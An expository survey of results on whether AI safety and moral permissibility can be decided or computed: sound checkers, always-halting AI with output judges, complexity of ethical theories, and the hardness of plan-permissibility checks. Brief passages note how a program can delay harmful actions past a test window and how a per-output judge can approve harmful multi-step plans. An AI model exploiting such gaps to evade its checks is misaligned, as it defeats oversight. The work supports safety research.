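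Every sound checker still misses some safe programs. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. Because the checker is sound, it never accepts a certificate for this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. A stronger checker could certify it but would miss another program built the same way.

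A practical gatekeeper can therefore answer "unknown". The eBPF verifier, which screens programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the machine checks before running the program. Both approaches reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this doesn't matter if the gatekeeper has a confirmable set that contains every program it must admit and none it must reject.

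Pérez-Acle also measured how often safety checks fail on ordinary programs. On a simple model computer, sound methods settled the safety of 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs with one to four instructions. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, an eight-step test run missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step run missed no unsafe programs of any length. Harmful actions in random programs rarely come late. A program written to defeat the checker can delay them until just after the test ends, so these figures are little reassurance about untrusted code.

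### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed building only AI systems that are certain to halt. The preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes how this would work. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation on each input. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs.

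Filtering the outputs takes less work. A judge program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default that it accepts. The filtered system then produces an output that the judge accepts on every input, whatever the network does. Halting becomes uncertain again when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, but a counter can force the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

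Knowing that a program always halts does not make its conduct decidable. Englert and colleagues' switch software always halts, and quickly, but whether it ever endangers the workers is still undecidable because its inputs can have any length. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive test works in principle because the inputs have a fixed size, but it is infeasible in practice, since even a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

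No fast method works for all programs, even with a time limit. Suppose a checker is always right about whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Pérez-Acle constructs a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before T steps had passed, the program would have time to make the prediction false, so the checker must take roughly T steps on this program. In the worst case, an infallible check therefore takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs.

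The filter removes the need to check every input, but someone has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. They also acknowledge that a machine can always halt and still be provably misaligned. A judge that evaluates one output at a time may approve each step of an agent's plan even though the steps together cause harm.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system gives no guarantee about the systems it may turn itself into. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. This rules out a general method for certifying properties of finite systems of every size at once. But designers can require each new version to pass its own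 check before it runs, and if the hardware has a fixed amount of memory, there are only finitely many possible versions. The checks are then decidable, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation they require.

### How much computation moral decisions take

Complexity theory studies the time and memory needed to solve decidable problems. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) uses it to analyse the problems that three families of moral theory pose for a machine. A problem counts as tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

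Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Suppose an oracle immediately reports the value of any plan. An agent needs n questions to find the best of n single actions. If it can combine actions, and a combination can have any value, it must ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, since any it skips might be the best. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 plans if order matters. Twenty actions give about a million combinations, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ordered plans. The agent needs this many questions because the actions can interact arbitrarily. If their values simply added up, it could ask n questions and choose every action with a positive value.

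Real agents have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect the probabilities of others. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. Choosing the best strategy in an environment the agent can only partly observe is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited number.

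Deontological rules seem to need much less computation if the machine has stored the right action for every situation, because it can look the action up in one step. Someone must first work out all of those actions, though, and the machine must recognise which situation it is in. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the preprint of Stenseke's article, illustrates this with the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". An agent that consults only its own preferences has little to check. Comparing two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people takes 80 billion checks, which a computer can do, but nobody knows all those preferences.

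Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a learning problem, since virtue theories emphasise learning from experience. The resources required then include the examples a learner needs, and a bad sample can mislead it. In the worst case, a learner that explores by trial and error may need a number of actions exponential in the number of possible states just to reach a goal. Some mistakes are also too serious to allow for the sake of learning.

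Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is convincing if "perfect" means finding the best action in every case with realistic resources. But the supporting results concern worst cases, and Stenseke acknowledges that hard problems can be manageable when they are small or have a helpful structure. Limited resources can even improve behaviour. Standard game theory predicts constant defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, but Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

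### Judging a plan of one action

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) studied how hard it is to check whether a plan satisfies a moral principle. Their deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself, so a program can check the actions one by one. Their utilitarian principle permits a plan only if no reachable state has a higher utility than the state in which the plan ends. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a plan.

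The hardness proof starts from ordinary planning, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of the available actions leads to a given goal. This problem was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

1. Take any planning problem and add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which are false at the start. Each has a utility of 1 when true, and nothing else has any utility.
2. Add an action that can make g₁ true at any time, and another that makes g₂ true only if the original goal has been reached.
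3. Consider the plan that consists only of making g₁ true. It ends with a utility of 1.
4. A utility of 2 requires g₂ as well, so it is reachable exactly when the original problem has a solution.
5. The one-action plan is therefore permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution.

For example, suppose a robot can feed one person immediately but must solve a puzzle with heavy crates to reach a second. Feeding only the first person is permissible if the puzzle has no solution. Any fast method for judging such plans could also be used to solve every planning problem quickly. This construction resembles the earlier one that reduced the halting problem to the question of whether a machine causes harm, except that the puzzle has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search always ends.

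Other principles that compare a plan with alternatives are also hard to check. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle permits a plan that ends in some harm only if the harm would remain whichever action or combination of actions the agent left out. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion such combinations. Checking the principle is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to verify once someone points it out but probably hard to find. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), even deciding whether an event in a causal model counts as harm is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that deciding whether an agent's moral values conflict in a given planning problem is PSPACE-complete.

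A designer can avoid this problem by using a weaker standard. For instance, a program can easily check whether a plan ends with more good than bad by simulating it and adding up the utilities. But the robot would pass this check after feeding only one person, even if the crates were easy to move.
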